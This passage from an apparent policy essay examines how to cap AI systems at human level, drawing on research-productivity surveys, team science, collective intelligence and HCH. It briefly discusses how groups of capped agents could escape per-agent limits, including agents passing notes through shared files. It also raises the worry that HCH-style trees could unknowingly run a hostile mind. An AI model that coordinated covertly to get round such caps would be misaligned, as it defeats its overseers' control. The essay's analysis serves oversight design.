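Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Amodei's definition of each of his AI geniuses as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. No laureate comes close to that in so many fields, so these geniuses aren't copies of anyone. Even one of them would exceed a ceiling set by a single person.

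### Good students and revolutionaries

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, expects "a country of yes-men on servers" rather than top scientists if AI keeps developing as it has been. He first cites his own experience. He got top marks all through school and won a place at MIT, but found as a doctoral student that he was a mediocre researcher, because he could rarely invent anything that wasn't already in a book and found it hard to doubt what he had learned.

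Wolf concludes that a genius's talent differs in kind from a good student's. Copernicus put the sun at the centre when everything he had read put the earth there. Biologists had treated CRISPR as a bacterial immune system for years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. AI tests, by contrast, mostly ask hard questions whose answers somebody already knows. Fortune (2025) reports that Wolf made the same point about the board game Go, saying that inventing it would be a greater feat than mastering it.

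The stories about geniuses who did badly at school are weak evidence, because people remember them for being surprising. The Olympiad results point the other way, since gold medallists are far more likely to win a Fields Medal than people with doctorates from the best programmes. Part of Wolf's case is also out of date. He wrote that language models had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

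But Wolf had predicted that AI would soon write more elegant proofs than the best mathematicians, and he considered that a straight-A student's achievement because someone else had posed the problem. The wave of proofs therefore doesn't refute his main claim. In August 2026, models were still close to chance at judging which research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Wolf suggested a more direct test, which is whether a model with no knowledge of a recent discovery can come up with the questions that led to it.

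His objection applies to systems that resemble top scientists only in their exam results. A faithful copy of Einstein would doubt common sense as readily as Einstein did. A cap set at the level of "a top scientist" is hard to apply in practice, because a system could pass every available test at that level and still lack what made the scientist valuable, or could acquire that quality later without any change in its test scores.

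### Eight researchers' guesses

Several calculations of what better researchers are worth are based on a survey of eight people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to imagine two versions of their company, one where every researcher was as good as the company's best and one where every researcher was as good as its median. The median answer was that the first version would make progress 6.25 times as fast. Choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25, which leaves a factor of roughly 1.9 for engineering and everything else. The two forecasters had guessed 4 before they saw the answers.

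No real company consists entirely of median researchers, so replacing its staff with people at the level of the best would gain less than a factor of 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company is halfway between the two imaginary ones in multiplicative terms, so they used the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5, with a range from 1.25 to 5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then reduced the result because copies all have the same weaknesses. An engineer who is stuck can ask a colleague with a different background for help, but a copy can only ask other copies. They "wildly guess" that this multiplies progress by between 0.28 and 0.95 (the lower figure in their table is 0.25). The middle of that range is about a half, which cancels most of the gain from quality.

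| Gain from raising everyone to the best | Diversity factor 0.25 | Diversity factor 0.5 | Diversity factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 4.75 |

Each entry compares the pace of a company staffed by copies with that of a real company of the same size. On the central estimates, the copies are only a quarter faster. In three of the nine cases they are slower than the people they replaced, so the published numbers aren't enough to conclude that a company should want to make the swap. However, copies would also be cheaper and far more numerous.

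Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that two methods gave similar totals for a large, fast workforce of copies, 26 and 24 times the normal pace. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both totals include the same factor of 2.5 and only the first includes the diversity penalty, which would reduce the second to about 12. They rejected a third method's total of 417 as too high.

The second method started from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much mental work, and expected AI progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast. Because this scenario copies the whole staff, it keeps the company's mix of people, and a cap based on it would need thousands of reference humans.

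In December 2025 the forecasters' group replaced its earlier model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the research taste of someone at the 99.9th percentile at about 3.7 times the median. That is close to the survey's 3.25 and to the factor of 4.1 that Daniel and Todd calculated for the citation quality of physicists' papers. Three similar estimates are stronger evidence than one, but the physicists' figure includes reputation, and the other two rest on what a handful of AI researchers believe about their colleagues. No experiment has compared what an average team and a brilliant one discover with the same computers.

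### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

A company without any geniuses may be easier to imagine than a company made up of them. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three AI companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
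| Quality | everyone at the median | the usual mix | everyone world-class |
| Working time | one week | one year | 50 years |

The 50 years stand for a year of work by staff who are 50 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of the time or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and most likely about 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where better staff stop making much difference.

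Greenblatt made the increase in staff much larger than the decrease because large groups waste more effort on coordination. He treated output as proportional to headcount raised to a power, using 0.7 for the smaller companies and 0.3 for the larger. Going from 800 to 4,000 people then multiplies output by 3.1, and going from 4,000 to 200,000 multiplies it by 3.2.

The two steps are harder to balance on researcher quality. The step down to SlowCorp removes the best researchers, while the step up to AutomatedCorp keeps them and improves everyone else. If a few excellent people choose the research direction and the rest carry it out, losing those few would be disastrous, but making the rest equally good at choosing it would add little.

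The size of this effect depends on how people's abilities are combined. Suppose three people in a company of 1,000 have 3.7 times the research taste of the others. If only the average counts, the three raise the company's taste by less than 1 per cent, and replacing everyone else with copies of them would make it nearly 3.7 times as good. If the three already choose every important experiment, the company already has nearly all the benefit of their taste, and copies would add almost nothing. The AI Futures Model uses the average. When a reader objected that top researchers set the direction for others, a modeller replied that the group had planned to change this but had run out of time.

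The same uncertainty affects the figure of 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland's respondents compared two imaginary companies, but nobody asked them where a real company falls between the two. If a real company's best people already make it 5 times as fast as the all-median company, it can speed up only by a further factor of 1.25.

Greenblatt raises this objection and proposes a repair: all of SlowCorp's staff could become worse by the gap between the median and the best, and all of AutomatedCorp's could become better by the same amount. This restores the symmetry, but it makes AutomatedCorp's best researchers far better than any human, and a cap at the best human's level would rule them out. His other defence has the same weakness. He imagines slower aliens, whose researchers are only as good as our median ones, wondering whether a move to something like NormalCorp would be worthwhile. The aliens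 would gain researchers better than any they had ever had, which a company doesn't do by copying its own best researcher.

The comparison is therefore a good argument that speed and superhuman quality would matter, but much weaker evidence of what copies of the best existing scientist would be worth. Greenblatt also assumes that the copies have overcome their lack of diversity, the problem that halves Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimate.

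### Turning quality into headcount

One forecaster asks how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Suppose that making every researcher one standard deviation better speeds up progress as much as tripling the staff, and that tripling the staff makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further standard deviation has the same effect, then making every researcher three standard deviations better is equivalent to having 27 times as many researchers (3 × 3 × 3) and makes progress about 3.4 times as fast (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5).

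The forecaster offered these figures as an illustration, but they fit the other estimates surprisingly well. The 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so a factor of 3.7 over that distance is a factor of 1.53 per standard deviation.

The conversion into headcount is much less certain than the pace. If pace is proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers, then a gain in quality that multiplies the pace by *g* is worth

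*N* = *g*^(1/λ)

times as many researchers. The forecaster's example implies that λ is about 0.37. Greenblatt's two values are 0.3 and 0.7.

| Gain in pace from quality | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.37 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (real company to all best) | 21 | 12 | 4 |
| 3.4 (three standard deviations) | 58 | 27 | 6 |
| 6.25 (all median to all best) | 450 | 143 | 14 |

An inspector could defend counting one top researcher as equal to almost any number of ordinary ones from 4 to 450.

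Several steps in this chain of reasoning could be wrong. The first assumes that each standard deviation is worth as much as the last. The only direct evidence is a survey of 12 people for the AI Futures Model. Their answers implied that a standard deviation near the top is worth about as much as one lower down, but nobody knows whether this holds beyond the best human. At nine standard deviations above the median, the model's factor would be about 50, though the model includes limits that reduce it.

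The second assumption is that extra researchers keep helping without limit. The forecaster calls this "unrealistic in the extreme" for real people. In the model, a genius who makes a field move ten times as fast equals about 500 average researchers, but perhaps no number of average researchers could do the same. The forecaster hopes that the two errors cancel, since the model uses headcount only as a unit of quality. That may be good enough for a forecast but not for a cap, because a rule that counted 500 ordinary systems as one genius would treat two very different dangers as the same.

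Such estimates can change a lot when one input is corrected. The forecaster's model implied that ten times as much effective training compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, would make research 4 times as fast. A check against the survey of eight gave only 1.5 times. A reader then noticed that the check used 2.5 where it should have used 6.25, and correcting this raised the result to 2.2 times. That is still well below 4, and the forecaster conceded that the model may give too much weight to quality.

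### Copying Ava

In a published exchange, two commenters discussed whether a company with a talented machine-learning researcher called Ava should make 100 copies of her or hire 100 more people.

The first commenter preferred copies because a company hiring from a limited pool gets steadily worse people, while every copy is as good as Ava. The copies start with the same ideas and training, but engineers often retrain, so the copies could move into different specialities. This commenter expected 100 copies to do very nearly 100 times Ava's work.

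The second agreed about the first few copies but thought a large company of Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", with all her blind spots and biases. Science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement, and asking a chatbot for project ideas five times doesn't produce ideas that are five times as good.

The estimates above give a rough idea of who is right. In a pool of 1,000 researchers, the best is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the middle and the hundredth-best about 1.3. If each standard deviation multiplies skill by 1.5, the hundredth-best has about 45 per cent of Ava's skill. The company should then prefer the hundredth copy to the ordinary hire only if more than about 45 per cent of the copy's work doesn't repeat what the other copies have done.

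Retraining helps the first commenter's case, but the company would no longer have identical copies. If one Ava spends five years on chip design and another on biology, the group can do things that the original Ava couldn't. A single-person ceiling would still hold for each of them, but a single system that combined what they had learned would exceed it. Merging knowledge this way is impossible with people but might be possible with software.

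### How much copies repeat one another

Some evidence on repetition comes from AI systems that propose research. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 ideas from AI agents in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. The agents started from sets of five papers and were told to be original. Tang and Yang mapped the text of each idea to a point in a space where similar meanings are close together, then measured the average distance between ideas in the same area.

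The average distance between ideas was 0.554 for the agents and 0.599 for human papers, so the agents' figure was 7.5 per cent lower. The agents' ideas were less varied in 11 of 12 fields, with mathematics the exception. Using several language models helped only slightly, since the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570. The agents also stayed closer to the papers they started from than human scientists who later cited those papers did.

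The average distance between ideas can stay high even when many are near-duplicates, so the seemingly small gap of 7.5 per cent between a few programs and thousands of scientists may understate how much the programs repeat themselves. Five variations on one good idea are worth little more than the idea itself. Stronger models may do better, since four of the five language models were small ones that anyone can download, but the strongest in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas.

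*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI, shows how a team of people can outperform a more capable AI. People differ in their strengths and weaknesses, while copies of one AI model have much the same ones. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe might each score 90 on a different one of three tasks and 40 on the other two. An AI that scores 80 on every task has a much higher average than any of them, but it still scores 80 on each task however many copies the firm runs. If each person does their best task, the team scores 90 on all three. Three copies of Ana would do worse than either, scoring 90 on one task and 40 on the other two.

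### Apples within reach

Even copies that never repeated one another could run out of discoveries they are able to make. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can find apples at any height, while AI agents are cheaper and faster but can reach only a fraction λ of them (a different quantity from the λ in the headcount formula). The share of apples left on the tree is

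λ*e*^(−*r*(H)*x*(H) − *r*(A)*x*(A)) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*r*(H)*x*(H)),

where *x*(H) and *x*(A) are the spending on humans and agents, and *r*(H) and *r*(A) are the rates at which they find apples. The first term is the apples that both can reach, and the second is those that only humans can.

For example, suppose that agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples and that each agent picks half of the reachable ones that are left. Each human can reach all the apples and picks a quarter of those left. One agent picks more than one human (30 per cent of the apples against 25), and two agents pick slightly more than two humans (45 per cent against 44). But five humans pick more than five agents (76 per cent against 58), and no number of agents can pick more than 60 per cent.

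Cunningham and Shetty's examples from early 2026 fit this pattern. An agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy said the changes were real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, people devised one new method that cut the time by 21 per cent, while two improvements from AI systems cut it by about 1 per cent each.

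Cunningham and Shetty value the agents' improvements at about a week of professional work in total in one passage and about a month in another, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Agents have also improved a great deal since March 2026. In the model, a better generation of agents quickly makes the improvements that were beyond the previous generation, then stalls again.

The model describes agents with a fixed reach, while a top scientist's reach is higher and can grow, but the argument still applies to some extent. The first scientist able to see a certain kind of result has many to find, because nobody else could have found them before her. Part of her value comes from being the only one with that ability. Copying her would remove that part, since her first copy would have to share the results with her and her thousandth would find most of them already taken.

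### When genius is no longer scarce

In *Genius on Demand*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model what happens when an organisation can have as many AI geniuses as it wants. They explain what they mean by a genius with a story about von Neumann, who was asked a puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly goes back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. How far does the fly travel? The cyclists meet after an hour, so the answer is 15 miles. Von Neumann answered instantly, but said he had added up the infinite series of the fly's trips rather than using this shortcut.

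In the model, routine workers apply what is already known, and geniuses work out new answers. Questions lie along a line, with one known answer in the middle. At a distance *d* from it, a routine worker's answer is worth 1 − *d*/*q*, or nothing if *d* is greater than *q*. A genius's answer is worth 1 − *ηd*², where *η* measures how quickly the work gets harder. The same formula applies to AI geniuses, but their *η* is at least as high as the human one, so they are at best as good as human geniuses.

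While geniuses are scarce, a manager usually gives them questions just beyond the reach of routine workers, rather than those furthest from existing knowledge. Once AI geniuses are plentiful, human geniuses move to the furthest questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Routine workers keep their jobs only until the organisation adjusts, and then lose all of those jobs if the AI's *η* is at most 1/*q*².

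The formulas also give the value of unlimited copies. Let the line have length 1, with *q* = 0.4 and an *η* of 3 for AI. Routine workers alone produce a total value of 0.4, because they do poorly on distant questions and can't answer the furthest at all. An unlimited supply of AI geniuses produces 0.75, which is less than twice as much, because each question needs only one good answer.

That limit depends on an assumption Wolf would reject, that the questions come from outside and the answers don't lead to new ones. In real research, a good answer often opens up an unknown field, which gives more copies something to work on. The model greatly understates the copies' value if they can also ask good questions, but it may be about right if they can only answer them, like Wolf's straight-A students.

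### Experiments and equipment

Most of Forethought's five interviewees thought computing power for experiments would limit progress more than anything else. One said researchers already have a backlog of experiments. Small experiments can replace only some of the large ones, because certain techniques fail in small models but work in large ones. Another interviewee pointed to robotics, protein folding and nuclear fusion, where researchers need data from the physical world, and thought the best use of abundant thinking might be to design better laboratories.

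Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that an AI researcher with a tenth of the usual computing power would work at 40 per cent of the usual pace. On that assumption, ten copies sharing one researcher's computing power would do four times as much work as one researcher using all of it. The two forecasters expect a company with 30 times as many researchers but the same equipment to make only three times the progress, a figure they chose by brainstorming what the extra people could do.

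Outside AI research, the physical steps often take longer. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide science into four stages: finding a question, forming an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. A thousand copies of a great chemist might propose excellent drug molecules in an afternoon, but someone would still have to make them and test them in patients. The three economists cite a calculation by growth economist Chad Jones that if thinking accounts for about a third of the economy and machines did all of it instantly and for free, output would rise by only 50 per cent, because the other two-thirds would take as long as before.

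History partly supports this caution. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the US think tank EIG, points out that the world has already added a great many researchers, which fits poorly with economic models in which more researchers bring more growth. But most of those researchers were ordinary, and better research taste makes up for a shortage of equipment in a way that more researchers can't.

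Where equipment is scarce, a regulator should worry more about improvements in the quality of each copy than about the number of copies. The regulator can also restrict what the copies do there by controlling their access to laboratories and computers. Pure mathematics and much computer hacking need little equipment, so the number of copies matters much more in those fields.

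## Teams and institutions as the reference

If copies of an AI system can talk to one another, they can divide up a job, check each other's work and pass on what they learn. Capping each copy at human level therefore doesn't cap the group at that level. Leahy's example of the computer showed the same for people. A 2015 paper measuring the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had 5,154 authors. Each did work that a trained person can do, but none could have built the accelerator, run the detectors and analysed the data alone.

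The rule "no more than humans can do" can refer to people working alone or to people working in organisations. Only the second reading would let a system measure the mass of the Higgs boson, carry out a moon landing or build a nuclear arsenal. That reading also sets no fixed ceiling, because organisations keep doing things that no earlier organisation had done.

### Why research moved to teams

In 1955 the average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors, and by 2000 it had 3.5. Expensive equipment explains some of this growth, but teams also became more common in fields that need little of it. In mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 per cent. Team papers in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955, and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Self-citation explains only a small part of that lead.

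The economist Benjamin Jones attributes the growth of teams to a "burden of knowledge". Scientists have to learn what their predecessors discovered before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but if they specialise they need colleagues. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones found that American inventors were becoming more specialised, more likely to work in teams and older when they produced their first invention.

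A language model that has read far more than any scientist is less limited by how much one individual can know. If people form teams mainly to combine what they know, one such model could replace a team without being better than any member at that member's own speciality.

Some scientists may already be using AI in place of colleagues. *This Time Is Different* (2026), an analysis of 4.8 million papers, found that teams using generative AI are smaller than teams using older kinds of AI. This doesn't prove that AI replaced anyone, since small teams may find the new tools more convenient. But the finding is one more reason to specify a year when setting a cap at "a five-person team".

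### Small teams and new ideas

If groups only did the same work faster, a regulator could treat a group as one fast agent. Researchers have long disputed whether large scientific teams also do a different kind of work.

It started with Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. They used a "disruption index", which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, *B* the number that cite both the paper and something in its reference list, and *R* the number that cite only something in its reference list. Then

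disruption = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

which runs from −1 to 1. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a highly cited paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared scientists with themselves on teams of different sizes. The published version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), covered more than 65 million works and became one of the best-known findings about teams.

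The finding that larger teams are less disruptive may be largely an error of measurement. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that larger teams cite more references. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely a later author who cites the paper is to also cite something on the list, which lowers the paper's disruption score even if it is just as original. When they deleted references at random until teams of every size had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. They then designed an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. On this index, the score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

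Huang and Xie tested their index on papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs, and it separated these from ordinary papers much better than the old index did. But this test has a weakness, because the new index also rises with a paper's citation count. For example, if a paper has a single reference, which 100 other papers cite, and nobody cites the two together, the paper scores 10/110, or 0.09, with 10 citations and 1,000/1,100, or 0.91, with 1,000. Prize-winning papers and papers by large teams both tend to have many citations, so the index may partly measure how well known a paper is.

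The original researchers blame a different error, counting citations over too short a period. Petersen and colleagues had found that larger teams were slightly more disruptive after allowing for the length of reference lists, but they counted only five years of citations. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced that result and then extended the period. From about ten years onwards, small teams were again more disruptive, which Lin and colleagues attribute to small teams' ideas taking longer to catch on. Huang and Xie, however, found that large teams were more disruptive over every period they tried, from two years to thirty. The question is still unsettled, as *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) described it.

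An inspector can't assume, then, that a large group of agents will only refine existing ideas and leave the dangerous new ones to individuals.

### Whether groups have an ability of their own

Psychologists have tried to work out what a group of people can do from its members' individual scores, and someone who has tested every agent in a group might hope to do the same.

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of its two studies, with 40 groups of three, a single factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in scores, about as much as general intelligence explains among individuals. This "c factor" also predicted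 how well a group played draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52), while the intelligence of the average member and of the cleverest member barely did.

Across both studies, the c factor correlated only weakly with the most intelligent member's score (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and in groups that shared speaking turns fairly evenly. If that is right, two groups of equally able agents could perform very differently because one has better rules for communicating.

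*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples of groups and found that Woolley or her associates had detected the c factor in every attempt, while independent researchers had always failed at least in part to reproduce it. About four-fifths of the studies were too small to detect the relationships they tested. The pooled correlation between the c factor and performance on other tasks was 0.26. Earlier reviews had found a correlation of 0.28 between members' average IQ and group performance, so each measure explains less than a tenth of the variation.

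Two other critics, Credé and Howardson, reanalysed six samples and concluded that no general factor explained much of how groups performed across tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied to them in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). Riedl, Kim and colleagues then pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) and found strong support for the factor. How members worked together predicted it best, followed by their individual skill. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol and two members of that team, Riedl and Woolley, analysed the same number of studies and groups and favoured three separate factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, beneath the general one.

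An inspector applying a cap has to test the group itself, whether Woolley or her critics are right. On Woolley's account, the test is needed because a group's ability depends on how its members interact. Her critics' account would require testing the group on each task that matters, because a group that does well on one may do badly on the next.

### One champion against 50,000 players

In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a single game over the internet against "the World", more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who voted on each move. Four young players recommended moves to the voters. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

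The World played far better than an ordinary crowd. In 1996 another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a team of online voters. Kasparov's opponents were better organised, largely thanks to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was already the US women's champion. She collected suggestions and refutations from an online forum into a single tree of analysis, and strong grandmasters began sending her ideas. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. After 14 moves, many commentators thought the World was at least equal. So the group probably played better than Krush would have alone, but not as well as Kasparov. The contest wasn't purely one mind against many, because Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players and the World used chess computers.

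Two more recent crowds failed to beat a single top player, despite their size. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat about 70,000 players in 2024, according to Paul in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In 2025, more than 143,000 players drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, by repeating the position in the endgame, as TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. One game each is too little evidence to judge whether the larger crowd was stronger.

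### Which tasks reward a group

Chess is hard to divide among several players. They can split up the possible replies to a move, but someone still has to judge the whole position, so a group plays roughly as well as the best judgement it can find and agree on. Working as a group helps much more in other kinds of work.

| What decides the result | Example | Does a cap on each agent hold for the group? |
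|---|---|---|
| The best member | Choosing a chess move | Roughly, though pooled analysis adds something |
| The average | Estimating how many people a disease will infect | Only if the agents all make the same errors |
| The division of labour | Measuring the mass of the Higgs boson | No |

Averaging helps because people's errors partly cancel out. If each person's estimate is typically off by 20 per cent and the errors are unrelated, the average of 100 estimates is typically off by only 2 per cent, which may be better than any of the 100 people can do reliably. But if they all share an additional error of 10 per cent, averaging does not remove it. Copies of one model are likely to share many errors, for the same reason that they propose similar research ideas.

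When labour can be divided, a group can do far more than any one member, because each needs only a small part of the knowledge and time the whole job takes. Most real projects combine divided labour with pooled judgments and insights that depend on one person. A drug company divides up the laboratory tests and averages its reviewers' opinions, but it may depend on one chemist to notice that a strange result matters. A group of capped agents would do the tests very well but might never notice that the result matters.

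### A planet with a million times as many people

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and used a thought experiment to show how far a group could go. He imagined a planet with a million times as many people as Earth, or about seven quadrillion. If one person in ten billion is a scientist like Newton or Einstein, 700,000 of them are alive there at once. Nobody on the planet is cleverer than the cleverest humans in history, so every inhabitant would stay within a cap set at the level of the best individual. But Bostrom thought their civilisation would count as a collective superintelligence because it would make discoveries very quickly.

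Bostrom thought such collectives do best on problems that divide into parts people can solve at the same time and check separately, and he doubted that numbers can always replace quality. His example was *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone and which a large team of hack writers probably couldn't equal.

He also noted that better communication can make a group hard to distinguish from a single mind. People exchange ideas slowly, through speech and writing. If software agents could read one another's memories directly, an inspector might struggle to tell whether a data centre held a thousand agents or one very large one. A cap on each agent would then have no clear meaning.

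### A tree of people with an hour each

In 2016, Paul Christiano proposed a more exact model of an organisation as part of a plan for training AI that people could trust. In this model, called HCH for "Humans Consulting HCH", a person has a limited time to answer a question but can put smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in the same way. Nobody could run this with real people. Christiano meant it to define what a careful person would conclude with almost unlimited help, which engineers could then train a model to approximate.

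If each person has one hour and can ask ten questions, a tree with five levels of copies below the person at the top contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 people, who together do about 56 years of full-time work. With ten levels, they do more than five million years of work, though each person is still an ordinary human working for one hour.

AI safety researchers have long argued about whether such a tree could reach any conclusion that a mind can reach. The case in favour is that a person with pencil and paper can carry out any single step of any computer program, so a big enough tree, with some way to pass results along, could run any program. If minds are a kind of computation, the tree could then do anything a mind can do, even though no person in it understands the result.

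Critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky reply that people who mechanically follow the steps of a program could be running a hostile mind without knowing it, which would defeat the purpose of building the tree out of trustworthy humans. If they have to understand what they are doing, the tree may get stuck, because some ideas take years to learn. A person who has never studied calculus can't use it well after reading a one-page answer from a copy who hasn't studied it either.

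Supporters can point to the Higgs paper, which 5,154 people produced although none of them understood all of it. But every physicist on it had studied for years and kept learning during the project. The central disagreement is whether expertise can be divided into pieces that fit into an hour, and nobody has shown that it can.

If the supporters are right, capping each step doesn't limit what the whole tree of agents can do. The critics may instead be right that one-hour agents would stall on the hardest problems. In that case, a developer could avoid the stall by letting agents run for months and keep notes, so limiting how long each agent may run and what it may remember would be a useful part of the cap.

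### What 950 agents found

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing system CRISPR. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did. A database search is easy to divide because each agent can search different sequences, so this is the kind of task where a group should do best.

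Credit for the discovery is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026).

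To judge whether the 950 agents exceeded a human-level cap, an inspector would have to choose an institution to compare them with. At human speed, 950 agents working for 21 hours do 19,950 hours of work, or about ten years of work for one person. A laboratory of ten people working for a year may therefore be a reasonable comparison. A group of 950 biologists working for 21 hours would be a poor one, because they would spend much of that time working out who should do what.

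The Copenhagen team may be the fairest comparison, since it was working on the same problem. If Mestre is right, one university team had already reached the result, so the agents exceeded it in speed but not in what they could discover. The comparison would still need to account for the team's size, the time it took and the databases it had, as well as any people who steered the agents. If a biologist told the agents where to look, the system that made the discovery was a biologist plus 950 agents, and it should be compared with a biologist who has a large human staff.

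### Writing a cap for a group of agents

A regulator could name an organisation as the ceiling, with a rule such as "In any month, the whole system may produce no more than a twelve-person laboratory of 2020 could produce with the same equipment." This limits the result, which is what the public cares about, and developers can't evade it by rearranging their agents. It is also very expensive to test. Having 30 such laboratories spend a month on the same project would mean paying for 30 person-years of work. Inspectors could instead use records of how long real laboratories took over past projects, but those records leave out many failed projects, so they would make human organisations look faster than they are.

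Counting copies takes much less effort, but the regulator must also account for speed and running time, because one agent running for a hundred days may do as much as a hundred agents running for one day. A limit on human-equivalent hours per project covers both, though a single agent can still do the work of several specialists in turn. Under a limit of 2,000 such hours, or one person's working year, Anthropic's search would have had to stop after about a tenth of the work, even if its agents were no faster than people.

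The regulator could also restrict communication. A group of 950 agents has 450,775 pairs that might exchange messages. If the agents may report only to a human who combines their results, the group's output depends on how much that person can read and understand. A looser rule might let each agent consult up to ten others, to a depth of two levels, which allows at most 111 agents in a tree. Inspectors would have to treat shared files and code as communication too, since agents can leave notes for each other there. HCH suggests that short questions and answers may be enough to coordinate a great deal of work if the tree is deep.

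Isolating the agents works best on projects that need many parts to fit together, such as designing a chip. It does little when one success is enough. A thousand agents trying to break into a bank's computers don't need to communicate, because only one has to get in, so the regulator would have to limit how many may try.

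## Whether a system that imitates experts stays at their level

Testing systems against people, let alone whole laboratories, is so expensive that a developer might look for a cap that holds without such tests. Imitation is a candidate because, under some conditions, a model that only copies its demonstrators provably does no better than they do. However, ordinary ways of training and running a model break those conditions.

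### Why a perfect copy can't beat its best demonstrator

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, start from a simple setting. A model sees a long list of questions, each with an answer from one of *k* experts chosen at random. Its training rewards it for giving a high probability to the answers the experts actually gave. With unlimited data, the best it can do is to match the average of their behaviour. If *f(i)* is the probability that expert *i* gives a certain answer, the model gives that answer with probability

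(*f*(1) + *f*(2) + … + *f*(*k*)) / *k*.

Someone who picked an expert at random for each question and repeated that expert's answer would behave in exactly the same way. The model's expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores *R(i)*, and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it:

*R*(model) = (*R*(1) + … + *R*(*k*)) / *k* ≤ the largest *R*(*i*).

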